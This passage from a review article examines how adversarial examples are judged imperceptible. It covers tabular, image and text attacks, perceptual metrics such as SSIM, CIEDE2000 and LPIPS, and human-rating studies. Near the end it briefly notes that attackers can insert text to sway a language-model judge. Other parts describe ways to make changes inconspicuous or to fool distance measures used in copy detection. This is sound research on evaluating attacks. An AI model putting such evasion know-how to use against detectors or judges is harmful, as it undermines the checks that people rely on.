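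The deviation scores also conflict with the sensitivity scores. A change that moves any one feature by k standard deviations has a Mahalanobis length of at least k. On COMPAS, the fast gradient sign attack on logistic regression had an average sensitivity of 2.82, summed over four numerical features. The largest of the four changes must therefore have averaged at least 0.7 standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis length must have averaged at least 0.7. But the reported average length is 0.058. One of the two scores must be wrong, perhaps because the covariance matrix was never inverted or the features were on different scales.

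### An outlier threshold

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to eleven datasets and four kinds of model, including two based on transformers. The researchers kept the four numerical properties and added a threshold for deviation. If data with n features are Gaussian, a record's squared Mahalanobis distance from the average follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. The researchers pick a significance level α, look up the value that a share α of ordinary records would exceed, and take its square root as the threshold. With two features and α = 5%, the threshold is √5.99, or about 2.45.

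This threshold applies to a record's distance from the average, but the formula in *TabAttackBench* applies it to the length of the change. The 20-year-old with two dependants lies 2.50 from the average and should count as an outlier, but the change that produced this record has length 2.24, which is below the threshold. Conversely, turning a 20-year-old with no dependants into a 60-year-old with four is a change of length 4.47, which is above the threshold, although both records lie 2.24 from the average. The outlier rate as defined therefore measures the share of large changes rather than the share of unusual records.

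The attacks with an ∞-norm budget generally fooled the models most reliably, while the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, produced examples closer to the originals. On Adult, the Carlini–Wagner attack moved records by 0.00 to 0.13 in Euclidean distance and DeepFool by 0.30 to 0.41, compared with 0.64 to 1.96 for most of the ∞-norm attacks. A distance of 0.00 doesn't show that an attack was subtle, because the Carlini–Wagner attack often changed almost nothing and, on some of the other datasets, barely did better than random noise.

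These comparisons scaled every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1 and usually used an ∞-norm budget of 0.3. If the ages in a dataset run from 20 to 80, this budget lets an attacker change someone's age by up to 18 years.

### Would an expert notice?

None of these four papers had an expert judge an altered record. Ballet and colleagues model the expert with a formula, and He and colleagues checked examples themselves against general knowledge and medical ranges. A limited search found no study in which loan officers, fraud analysts or malware analysts tried to pick out altered records, though one may exist. The claim that these scores measure what people notice is therefore untested.

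There is also reason to doubt this, because two papers weight features in opposite ways. Ballet and colleagues assume that an expert looks hardest at the features most strongly correlated with the label, so their attack, LowProFool, avoids changing those features. Erdemir and colleagues use the same correlations but give the most correlated features the least weight. If income has a correlation of 0.5 with the label and number of pets has one of 0.05, a change to income counts ten times as much as an equal change to number of pets under Ballet's weights, and a tenth as much under Erdemir's. Erdemir and colleagues chose their weights for training a defence, so those weights need not describe what an expert looks at, but the two sets of weights can't both be a guide to what a loan officer would question.

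On four credit datasets, LowProFool fooled the model 86% to 97% of the time. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's in Euclidean distance but shorter by Ballet's weighted distance, which the attack was designed to keep small. A later study by He and colleagues ran LowProFool on the Diabetes data. In one record, it raised a patient's glucose from 86 to 199, body mass index from 30.2 to 67.1 and age from 24 to 41.74, which would make a doctor suspicious even without seeing the original.

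A proper test could give loan officers a mixture of real and altered applications and ask which ones they would flag as suspicious. If the Mahalanobis distance measures plausibility, officers should flag altered applications that break a correlation more often than those that preserve it, even when the changes have the same Euclidean length.

### Categories, fixed attributes and rules

A covariance matrix is computed from numbers, but many columns in a table contain categories such as marital status. Numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 would arbitrarily make "single" closer to "married" than to "divorced". He and colleagues instead use one-hot encoding, in which each category gets its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. An attack can then produce a record that is 0.7 married and 0.3 divorced. In *TabAttackBench*, projected gradient descent changed about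 half of these columns. This may be because it starts from a random point, since a random change to a column at 0 or 1 would fall outside the allowed range half the time and be returned to its original value.

Some attributes shouldn't change at all. When He and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on Adult, DeepFool changed race in about 10% of the 6,513 records, sex in 5% and marital status in 17%. The other attacks didn't change these columns, but only because they couldn't change categories in this encoding. A very large weight can protect a fixed attribute, but someone has to know which attributes are fixed, because the covariance doesn't contain that information. Race, for example, may vary a lot across a dataset even though it doesn't change for any one person.

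Other rules link several features. In one COMPAS record, DeepFool changed a man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age category at "Greater than 45". Because the two features are correlated, the mismatch increases the Mahalanobis distance, but only by a finite amount that a large enough perturbation budget could allow. Without regularisation, the distance can strictly enforce an exact sum. If total debt equals card debt plus loan debt in every record, the variance in any direction that breaks the rule is zero, so the distance rules out such changes. It cannot enforce rules such as "if under 25, then this category", "no fewer than zero" or "whole numbers only" in this way.

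Attackers can change a file's features only in certain ways. Erdemir and colleagues note that some malicious Android apps need permission to use the phone's location, so an attacker can't remove that permission. The Windows attacks they tested added bytes to a file without changing its core functions, so they could raise the count of a byte value but not lower it. A Mahalanobis distance assigns the same length to an increase and an equal decrease.

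At an average training length of 25, the model trained only on changes to the features that byte-adding attacks affect caught 95.8% of the altered Windows malware, compared with 89% for the best model trained with a covariance matrix. The researchers rightly call this a best case, because they chose those features by looking at the same attacks they used in the test.

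## Image-quality measures and learned perceptual distances

Engineers were measuring visible damage to photographs long before adversarial attacks on neural networks, to learn how far they could compress a picture before people objected. Their scores are full-reference metrics, which compare an altered picture with its original. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, point out that these scores were designed for damage such as blur, compression blocks and noise, and that adversarial changes may have different properties.

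### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures one small window at a time, usually 11 × 11 pixels. Let m and m′ be the average brightness in the window before and after the change, s² and s′² the two variances, and c the covariance between the original and altered pixel values. The score for the window is

(2mm′ + C₁)/(m² + m′² + C₁) × (2c + C₂)/(s² + s′² + C₂)

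The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable in black or flat windows. For pixel values from 0 to 255, they are usually about 6.5 and 58.5. The left-hand fraction falls when the average brightness changes, and the right-hand fraction falls when the pattern changes. Identical windows score 1, and the picture's score is the average over all windows.

The table gives the formula's results for changes of equal Euclidean length, with a root mean square of 5 levels. The average brightness is 120, and the standard deviation is 2 on the wall and 40 on the gravel.

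| Change | Plain wall | Gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Random grain | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Every pixel brighter by 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Grain lowers the SSIM score far more on the wall than on the gravel, because the gravel's large variance contributes to both the numerator and the denominator, so the grain changes the ratio little. SSIM therefore includes a form of masking, which no p-norm does. It also penalizes uniform brightening much less than grain.

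Because SSIM averages similarity across the image, it can understate a large change to a small area. In an example from Sharif and colleagues, swapping one face for another gave an SSIM of 0.95, while adding noise gave 0.87. If nine tenths of a picture stay the same, the similarity in the remaining tenth can fall to 0.5 and the average will still be 0.95. SSIM also doesn't account for which patterns matter to people, and two faces have much the same layout of light and dark.

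A single changed pixel falls within at most 121 of the more than 80,000 SSIM windows in a 299 × 299 picture. Even if the similarity dropped to zero in all 121, the average would be about 0.999. This probably contributed to SSIM's poor result in Sen's experiment, where changing one red value could produce a visible speck. SSIM's scale may also have contributed, because for small changes 1 − SSIM grows with the square of the change. A tenfold spread in Euclidean length therefore becomes a hundredfold spread in 1 − SSIM, which counts heavily against SSIM in a comparison based on the ratio of the largest threshold to the smallest, unless the researchers take a square root first.

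### Colour difference

*Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) shows a plain green patch with the same random noise added to either its green or its blue values. The noise is visible when added to the green values but not when added to the blue, although both changes are the same size under every p-norm.

CIEDE2000, a standard formula for the difference between two colours, is meant to correct for this. A program first converts each pixel from red, green and blue into lightness, chroma (how vivid the colour is) and hue. If ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in these three quantities, the colour difference ΔE is given by

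ΔE² = (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R·(ΔC/S_C)·(ΔH/S_H)

Researchers set the weights S_L, S_C, S_H and R from large studies of people's colour judgements, and the weights depend on the colours being compared. S_C is 1 plus 0.045 times the average chroma of the two colours, so a chroma difference of 5.5 counts as 1 between two vivid colours with an average chroma of 100, but as 2.9 between two dull ones with an average of 20. For nearby colours, the formula gives a quadratic distance whose matrix comes from observers' judgements and changes with the colour.

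Zhao and colleagues score a whole image by taking the square root of the sum of squared ΔE values over all its pixels. This improves on Euclidean distance only in how it measures colour differences. The result is the same whether the changed pixels are scattered or gathered into a patch, as long as their colour differences stay the same.

Zhao and colleagues used this total in two attacks. One replaces the Euclidean penalty in the Carlini–Wagner attack with the colour total. The other takes many small steps, which increase the network's error while it still classifies the photograph correctly and reduce the colour difference once it misclassifies it. The table compares these attacks with two that minimise Euclidean length, on 1,000 photographs of 299 × 299 pixels. All four attacks succeeded on every photograph.

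| Attack | Euclidean length | Largest change, levels out of 255 | Total colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 |
| The same with a colour penalty | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 |
| DDN, another Euclidean attack | 0.82 | 7.6 | 112 |
| Alternating steps with colour | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57 |

Compared with DDN, the alternating attack made changes that were 38% larger in Euclidean distance but had about half the colour difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these larger changes are harder to see. However, they tested no observers and relied on example pictures and on the colour difference itself, which their attacks were designed to reduce.

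At these strengths, both kinds of change may be hard to see. Over 89,401 pixels, totals of 112 and 57 amount to root mean square differences of 0.37 and 0.19 per pixel, while colour scientists often treat a difference of about 1 between plain patches as barely visible. Zhao and colleagues accept that the benefit may be small for small changes, but they expect more benefit for attacks that make the network very confident in its wrong answer. For those attacks, the figures rose to 0.80 for DDN and 0.39 for the alternating attack. They also report that neither kind of attack hides its changes well in smooth areas of dull colour. To deal with texture, they tried weighting each pixel's colour difference by local variation, an idea they took from Luo's attack.

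### Distances between network activations

Richard Zhang and colleagues proposed Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) in 2018. It compares what two pictures do inside a network that someone has trained to classify photographs. Each layer of such a network produces a grid of positions, and at each position a list of numbers, the activations, which record how strongly different local patterns are present. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute the distance as follows:

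- run both pictures through the network and keep the activations from each layer;
- rescale the list at each position to a Euclidean length of 1;
- divide every number by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of the layer's grid;
- join all the numbers into one long vector φ(x) for the original and φ(x′) for the altered picture, and take the Euclidean distance between them.

Suppose a layer has two activations at each position, and at one position they change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Rescaling them to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If this happens at every position on a 10 × 10 grid, the layer alone contributes 0.28 to the distance, compared with 0.028 if it happens at only one position. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) adds nothing because the ratio of the two activations stays the same. This rescaling resembles the gain control in models of early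 vision.

For small changes, LPIPS is approximately a quadratic distance whose matrix differs from picture to picture. This matrix has the same form as W(x) for an observer whose responses all have equal, independent noise.

The "learned" in the name refers to extra weights that Zhang and colleagues fitted to people's similarity judgements. They found that the distance worked well without these weights. Laidlaw and colleagues leave them out, so the only human data in their version are the category labels used to train the network.

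### Ratings of attacked pictures

Fezza and colleagues tested fifteen full-reference metrics and three norms on attacked photographs. They cropped twelve ImageNet images to 299 × 299 pixels and altered each with six attacks at five strengths, which gave 360 pictures. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people viewed each altered picture beside its original, which they knew was on the left, and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

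The table shows how well some of the measures agreed with the average ratings. Before computing the linear correlations, the researchers fitted a flexible curve from each measure to the ratings.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
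| 0-norm | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| ∞-norm | 0.645 | 0.517 |

MAD, which treats faint and obvious damage differently, did best. Fezza and colleagues conclude that the norms are unsuitable and that the image-quality metrics are a solid alternative. The ∞-norm certainly did badly. Some of the attacks change nearly every pixel by the same amount and others change a few pixels a lot, so pictures with the same ∞-norm can look very different.

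For Euclidean distance, however, their conclusion does not follow from their results. By rank correlation, Euclidean distance beats SSIM and ties with the peak signal-to-noise ratio for second place among the eighteen measures. They tie exactly because, for pictures of one size, the ratio is a decreasing logarithmic function of Euclidean distance. The difference in their linear correlations, 0.962 for the ratio and 0.914 for Euclidean distance, can therefore only reflect how well the fitted curve suits each scale, not any information about human vision that the ratio adds.

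This is compatible with Sen's thresholds, where Euclidean distance failed badly. All six attacks in this study produce fine, noise-like patterns, whereas Sen and colleagues compared specks with squares and fading. The attack strengths also ranged widely. In the fast gradient sign attack, for example, the strongest setting was 200 times the weakest. Over such a range, nearly any measure that grows with the size of the change will put the pictures in roughly the right order. And four of the five grades describe changes that people can see, so the ratings measure annoyance more than the point at which people notice a change.

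### How often people notice

Laidlaw and colleagues tested more directly whether people notice changes to images, and used more varied changes. Online participants saw an ImageNet photograph and its altered version in random order and said whether the two were the same. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second gap between them. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants rarely reported changes that did not exist, answering "different" only 4.1% of the time when the images were identical.

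| Attack | Smallest limit | Middle limit | Largest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞-norm of 2, 4 and 8/255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Euclidean length of 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Small local warps | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, projected steps | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, penalty method | 14% | 27% | 45% |

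The 39% at 8/255 is well below the 60.8% that Xu's volunteers detected, probably in part because they could see both portraits at once.

For each combination of attack and limit, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier, and slightly lower when it used ResNet-50, a later and more accurate one. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS correlated better than Euclidean distance did. Some of its advantage must therefore come from the networks' structure, in which small filters respond to local patterns at several scales.

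The figure of 0.94 is based on 21 averages, one for each of seven attacks at three limits. If these are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.98. Averaging also removes the differences between pictures, so a distance could predict that strong recolouring is easier to see than weak noise without predicting which recoloured photographs people will recognise as altered. AlexNet's LPIPS set the limits for two of the seven attacks, so those pictures were not chosen independently of the measure under test.

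These two attacks also show that equal LPIPS limits do not guarantee equal visibility. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed 27% of the changes from the penalty method, which searches for the most damaging change and applies a penalty only when the change exceeds the limit. They noticed 9% of those from projected steps, a version of projected gradient descent. The projected steps did not use all of the distance the limit allowed, which may explain part of the gap. At a limit of 1, people still noticed more of the changes from the penalty method, 45% compared with 25%.

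For training, LPIPS was clearly more useful than the norms. Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures attacked within various limits, then measured the share of photographs that each classifier still labelled correctly under all five of the other attacks (the first five rows of the table, at the middle limit). This share was 32.5% after training with LPIPS, 12.3% with a Euclidean limit and 0.5% with an ∞-norm limit. One reason is that similarly visible attacks had similar LPIPS distances but very different norms, so a norm limit large enough to cover all of them would have been too large to train with. Accuracy on untouched photographs was lower after LPIPS training, at 72.6%, compared with 75.3% after Euclidean training and 89.1% after ordinary training.

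### Why a network's last layer did worse

Sen and colleagues also measured distance in a network's last layer and found that it fit people's thresholds worse than the pixel norms did. This seems to conflict with the 0.94, but the two studies differ in at least three ways.

The choice of layer probably matters most. LPIPS combines layers from throughout the network, including early ones that respond to edges and colours. The last layer mainly retains the information needed to classify the object, and Berardino and colleagues found that deeper layers predicted visibility less well. The last layer is an even worse guide for adversarial attacks, which succeed by altering the image in a way that people hardly see but that changes this layer's activations a lot. A distance based on the last layer will therefore overstate how visible the attack is.

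Laidlaw's attacks also all altered much of the picture, while Sen's changes ranged from altering a single red value to fading the whole photograph. LPIPS averages over positions, much as SSIM does, so a speck at one position in a hundred counts only a tenth as much as the same speck at every position. LPIPS might have done poorly on Sen's changes too.

The researchers also set different tasks and scored them differently. Sen's score is the ratio of the largest threshold to the smallest, so one badly judged speck can ruin it. Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether average distance rises with average visibility, and a correlation over 21 averages can be high even if single pictures are far off the line. Running LPIPS on Sen's thresholds would distinguish between these explanations, but nobody has done so yet.

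### Shifts, rotations and warps

Like Euclidean distance, a total of CIEDE2000 differences increases sharply when a picture moves slightly. SSIM has the same defect, at least for fine patterns. Suppose a window contains vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between 100 and 140. Moving the picture one pixel to the right turns every light stripe dark and every dark stripe light. The averages and variances stay the same, but the covariance changes from 400 to −400, so the score becomes

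(−800 + 58.5)/(800 + 58.5) ≈ −0.86

That is almost the lowest possible score, although the two sets of stripes look alike side by side. A one-pixel shift lowers the score much less for broad shapes because it changes them only at their edges.

CW-SSIM, a variant of SSIM, compares local wave patterns and was designed to give a high score if all the waves in a small region shift together. LPIPS also tolerates some shifting, because each activation in a deep layer summarises a large patch of the image. But it still compares activations at matching positions, and its early layers do so on much finer grids.

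The closest thing here to a human test is Laidlaw's study of local warps, which bend a picture slightly by moving pixels in different directions. People noticed 8%, 17% and 37% of the warps at the three limits. Unlike the p-norms, LPIPS gave the warps distances in line with those of equally visible noise. But a warp that few people notice is a gentler test than tilting a whole photograph by several degrees, which people see immediately but which doesn't change what they call the object. No single distance can predict both whether people notice a change and whether they change the label, because the tilt should get a large distance for the first and a small one for the second.

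### Recolouring and retexturing

Some attackers set no limit on distance. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) make large changes to colours and textures while trying to keep the result realistic.

Their recolouring attack uses a network that adds colour to greyscale photographs, guided by hints about the right colour at certain points. The attacker adjusts these hints until the classifier makes a mistake. To avoid unnatural colours, such as blue roads, the attack divides the photograph into eight areas of similar colour and estimates the colouring network's uncertainty about each one. It takes hints from the original photograph where the colour is predictable, as on a road, and makes large changes where many colours would look natural, as on an umbrella. In their tests, 50 hints from the four most predictable areas worked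 well. Too few hints gave unnatural colours, and 500 also gave unrealistic results because it was difficult to satisfy both the hints and the attack's target.

The texture attack adjusts an image until its texture approaches that of another photograph, measuring texture by how strongly pairs of features in adjacent layers of a network occur together. Textures from a randomly chosen photograph were clearly visible. The results looked most natural when the texture came from the photograph in the target category that most resembled the original.

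Both attacks fooled ordinary networks on at least 97% of photographs. Bhattad and colleagues ran user studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk and concluded that their pictures look realistic to people compared with those of other attacks, despite the large changes. The results of a later, larger study were much less favourable to the recolouring attack.

### Do unrestricted attacks look real?

Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example for a photograph x that has one correct label, which the model gives. The attacker's transformation must not be characterised by a p-norm limit on pixels, and the altered picture x′ must meet three conditions:

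- most people give x′ the same label as x;
- the model gives x′ a different label;
- |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how real a picture looks and E is an average over people and photographs.

The last condition is called imperceptibility, but it concerns whether altered pictures are inconspicuous, since participants never need to see the original beside the altered version. Altered pictures are compared with real photographs from the same collection, so they don't have to look better than their originals.

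Participants rated one picture at a time from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each saw 50 untouched photographs, 50 altered ones and six attention checks. The researchers invited 599 people who said they spoke fluent English and were not colour-blind, then tested their colour vision and their understanding of the task. They used ratings from 346 people, between 50 and 74 for each attack. They set Δ at 0.2 using simulations based on the first three experiments.

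The six attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist ∞-norm changes of 4/255, so faint noise would seldom have fooled it. Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise.

| Attack | Method | Fooled the network | Real photographs | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | shifts hue and saturation | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 |
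| cAdv | Bhattad's recolouring | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 |
| Natural Color Fool | recolours regions from a library of realistic colours | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | alters the diffusion model's internal code for the picture | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| AdvPP | samples pictures that keep the content and fool the network | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 |
| ACA | searches among pictures the diffusion model can generate | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 |

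Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, in which the attacker has to show that the gap is within 0.2. No attack came close to passing. AdvPP did best, but its gap of 1.11 is more than five times the tolerance. The gaps are so large that a test in the opposite direction would have found them significantly greater than 0.2, so the failures were not simply due to too few ratings.

People rated real photographs lower when they appeared alongside AdvPP and ACA images than alongside images from the cruder attacks. They also took longer, about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. They evidently judged each picture partly by comparison with the others in the experiment, so ratings from different experiments are not strictly comparable.

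The study's design also made the attacks easier to detect in some respects. The researchers had picked real photographs with no visible editing, and they asked people to look for modifications, which ordinary viewers would not do. The resistant network probably forced larger changes too. Bhattad's recolouring fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 99.8% of photographs but the resistant network on only 31%. That may explain much of the disagreement with the earlier user studies, as Fazlija and colleagues suggest. They add that attackers may choose their best pictures for publication. The standard of comparison also matters, because a picture can look more realistic than other attacks' output and still look less realistic than a photograph.

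In a seventh experiment, the researchers tested an attack designed to fool networks that were not used to develop it. It fooled the resistant network on only 3.6% of photographs, and the 108 successes scored −0.52, compared with 0.49 for real photographs.

### Fifteen metrics and six attacks

Fazlija and colleagues then asked whether any metric could have replaced the participants. Scores that compare whole collections of pictures did badly. A combined ranking of eight automated scores put Natural Color Fool first, although participants found it the most obviously modified of the six.

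They also computed fifteen full-reference metrics for every altered picture and compared them with the picture's average rating. TOPIQ, a learned quality score, matched the ratings best for four of the six attacks. The table also gives the approximate number of ratings behind each average, calculated from the number of participants and rated pictures.

| Attack | Ratings per picture | Best metric | Its rank correlation | TOPIQ | Worst metric |
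|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 8.8 | TOPIQ | 0.46 | 0.46 | SSIM, 0.07 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | PieAPP | 0.17 | −0.06 | VIF, −0.09 |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.7 | peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.15 | 0.13 | WaDIQaM, 0.03 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | TOPIQ | 0.27 | 0.27 | CW-SSIM, 0.01 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | TOPIQ | 0.10 | 0.10 | CW-SSIM, −0.16 |
| ACA | 2.3 | TOPIQ | 0.14 | 0.14 | CW-SSIM, 0.04 |

None of the fifteen metrics tracked people's ratings across all six attacks, and one of them, LPIPS, was not the best for any attack. The Natural Color Fool results are weak evidence against the metrics, because a typical picture had only one or two ratings, nearly all of them low, so even a perfect metric would have correlated poorly. The evidence from AdvPP is stronger. Each of its pictures had about ten ratings, more than for any other attack, and the best correlation was still only 0.10.

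The worst metrics may have performed poorly because they are insensitive to the changes some attacks make. Programs usually compute SSIM from brightness alone, while SemanticAdv changes hue and saturation. CW-SSIM tolerates small movements, and AdvPP tends to deform objects in the background.

These correlations are far below those in Fezza's study, which were 0.9 or higher, mainly because the task was different. Fezza's participants compared each picture with its original, as a full-reference metric does, while Fazlija's participants saw one picture and judged whether it looked real. A wall repainted in a plausible colour is far from the original by any of these metrics but doesn't look suspicious, whereas a small smear across a face is close to the original but immediately looks wrong. Fazlija's study is therefore good evidence against using these metrics to decide whether a picture is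 inconspicuous, but much weaker evidence about whether they predict when people can tell two pictures apart.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, was an unreliable substitute for people when the researchers gave it the same task of rating single pictures. It rated 96% of real photographs as real and usually caught the colour attacks, but it flagged only 29% of the AdvPP pictures. It rated the AdvPP pictures 0.50 on average, while people rated them −0.52.

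### Attacking the distance itself

LPIPS is computed with a neural network, so an attacker can use the network's gradients against it, just as against a classifier. The attacker can search within a small pixel budget for the change that moves φ(x) the furthest, which gives two pictures that look identical a large distance. This could help someone evade a program that looks for copies of a banned picture. The attacker can also search for an obvious change that barely moves φ(x). This second attack is the more serious problem when the distance serves as a budget, because the budget would then permit changes that everyone can see.

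The choice of network also affects which changes a limit allows. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked a classifier that they had trained with LPIPS computed from its own activations. The classifier stayed correct on 53.8% of photographs under the penalty method when its own activations set the limit, but on 2.4% when AlexNet's activations set a comparable limit. Its training against attacks limited by its own activations partly explains the difference. Its answer also depends on those activations, so limiting them restricts the attack more directly, while an attacker limited by AlexNet can look for changes that affect the classifier but barely affect AlexNet's activations.

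Researchers have tried to make learned distances harder to attack. R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS trained on attacked pictures, and the same kind of training can make a sturdier distance out of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. LipSim instead uses a network built so that its output can never move further than its input:

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

where both sides are Euclidean lengths. Suppose that, by the distance between outputs, picture A is 2 units from a reference picture and picture B is 3 units from it. An attacker who alters A by a Euclidean length of less than 1 cannot make it appear further away than B, whatever the change looks like. This is a proof and does not depend on which attacks anyone has tried.

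However, the inequality only sets an upper limit on the distance. It keeps short changes from receiving large distances, but a long, obvious change can still receive a distance of zero. It also brings back the measure that LPIPS was supposed to replace, because Euclidean length now determines which changes must count as small. Turning an 8 into a 3 by erasing strokes can take a change with a Euclidean length of about 5. A distance with this guarantee can therefore place the two digits at most about 5 apart, the same limit that applies to harmless specks of that length.

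## Measuring whether meaning is preserved

A reader who compares two versions of a sentence can find every change, except in cases such as a letter swapped for an identical-looking one from another alphabet. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) conclude that text has no clear equivalent of an indistinguishable change to an image. They instead propose four conditions, some or all of which an attack may need to meet. The altered text should keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, change few characters, and not look altered. A pirated book, for example, can look altered as long as it keeps its content.

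Researchers want adversarial changes to preserve meaning mainly so that the correct label stays the same. It usually does, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If a classifier sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. It is easier to find changes that alter the meaning but not the label. For example, a film review can lose most of what it said about the plot and still be clearly favourable.

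### One sentence and three edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The table applies it to three edits of the sentence "I would recommend this film."

| Edited sentence | Edit distance | Words changed or added | How a person reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would recomend this film. | 1 | 1 | same meaning, with a typing error |
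| I would recommend this movie. | 5 | 1 | same meaning |
| I would not recommend this film. | 4 | 1 | opposite meaning |

The inserted "not" is closer to the original than the synonym is, so any edit-distance limit that allows "movie" also allows "not", which reverses the verdict. Counting words doesn't distinguish the three edits. Even a single letter can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "I would not recommend this film" becomes "I would now recommend this film". Euclidean distance has the same problem with pictures, because deleting a distant bird is a smaller change than moving it.

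### Distances between sentence embeddings

Most attacks on text therefore use a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its training is supposed to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. Researchers usually compare two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If both have length 1, then

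‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

so, as Morris and colleagues point out, requiring a minimum cosine similarity is the same as setting a maximum Euclidean distance. A similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.2, and 0.85 to about 0.55. Any advantage over Euclidean distance between pixels or characters must come from the encoder.

Encoders agree with people fairly well on ordinary sentences. Morris and colleagues cite results on the STS Benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which several attacks use, had a correlation of 0.782 with the ratings. A version of BERT, a widely used language network, reached 0.865 after training for this task. The two encoders therefore account for about 61% and 75% of the variation in the ratings.

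Pairs produced by an attack are less ordinary because the two texts share nearly all their words and the attacker keeps trying replacements until one fools the classifier and still passes the similarity test. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested the Universal Sentence Encoder on such pairs. They started from news reports altered by TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for close neighbours until the classifier's output changes. They then put other words in the same places, replacing one to ten words per report.

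Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even random common words generally left it above 0.80, and the minimum similarity that attacks require is often about 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee did not test negation, but inserting "not" also leaves the other words in place, so in a long review it would probably pass.

Attacks often also compare the embeddings of single words, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee measured how well this similarity separates synonyms that fit the sentence from other replacements. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

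| Replacement to tell apart from a fitting synonym | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym of the word in another sense | 0.627 |
| Another form of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend" | 0.433 |

The adjustment works for antonyms, but the score of 0.433 means that other forms of a word tend to be more similar to it than its synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore removes many good synonyms and keeps replacements that break the grammar.

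### Two-way entailment and language models as judges

A stricter test is whether each sentence implies the other. "I liked the film and the music" implies "I liked the film", but not the reverse, so the two differ in meaning even though they don't contradict each other. Researchers can test this with a classifier trained on sentence pairs that people have labeled as implication, contradiction or neither. A good classifier should detect the inserted "not".

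Two-way entailment can also reject harmless changes. "Great" implies "good", but "good" does not imply "great", so the test rejects a swap that leaves a review just as favourable. It misses differences in tone, too. "The film lasts two hours" and "The film lasts two whole hours" imply each other, but only the second sounds like a complaint.

Entailment classifiers can also be attacked. In tests by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler fooled BERT on 94.5% of the examples it attacked in one entailment dataset and 95.1% in another, though some of the word swaps had probably changed the correct answer. With much stricter limits on the swaps, the rates fell to 7.2% and 14.8%, which are still high for a classifier used to check whether other attacks preserve meaning.

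Researchers can ask a general-purpose language model more specific questions, such as whether an edit changes the reviewer's verdict. But the answer may depend on how the question is worded, the model may make the same mistakes as the model under attack, and an attacker can add text meant to influence the answer. The model's judgments can also match people's on most material but not on the output of one attack, as happened with GPT-4o on the AdvPP pictures in the study by Fazlija and colleagues.

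Many prompts to a language model are commands or questions, which are neither true nor false, so entailment doesn't directly apply to them. One solution is to check whether the original and edited prompts have the same correct answers. By this test, changing "list" to "name" in "List three causes of the war" preserves the meaning and changing "three" to "four" does not, though both edits replace one short word.

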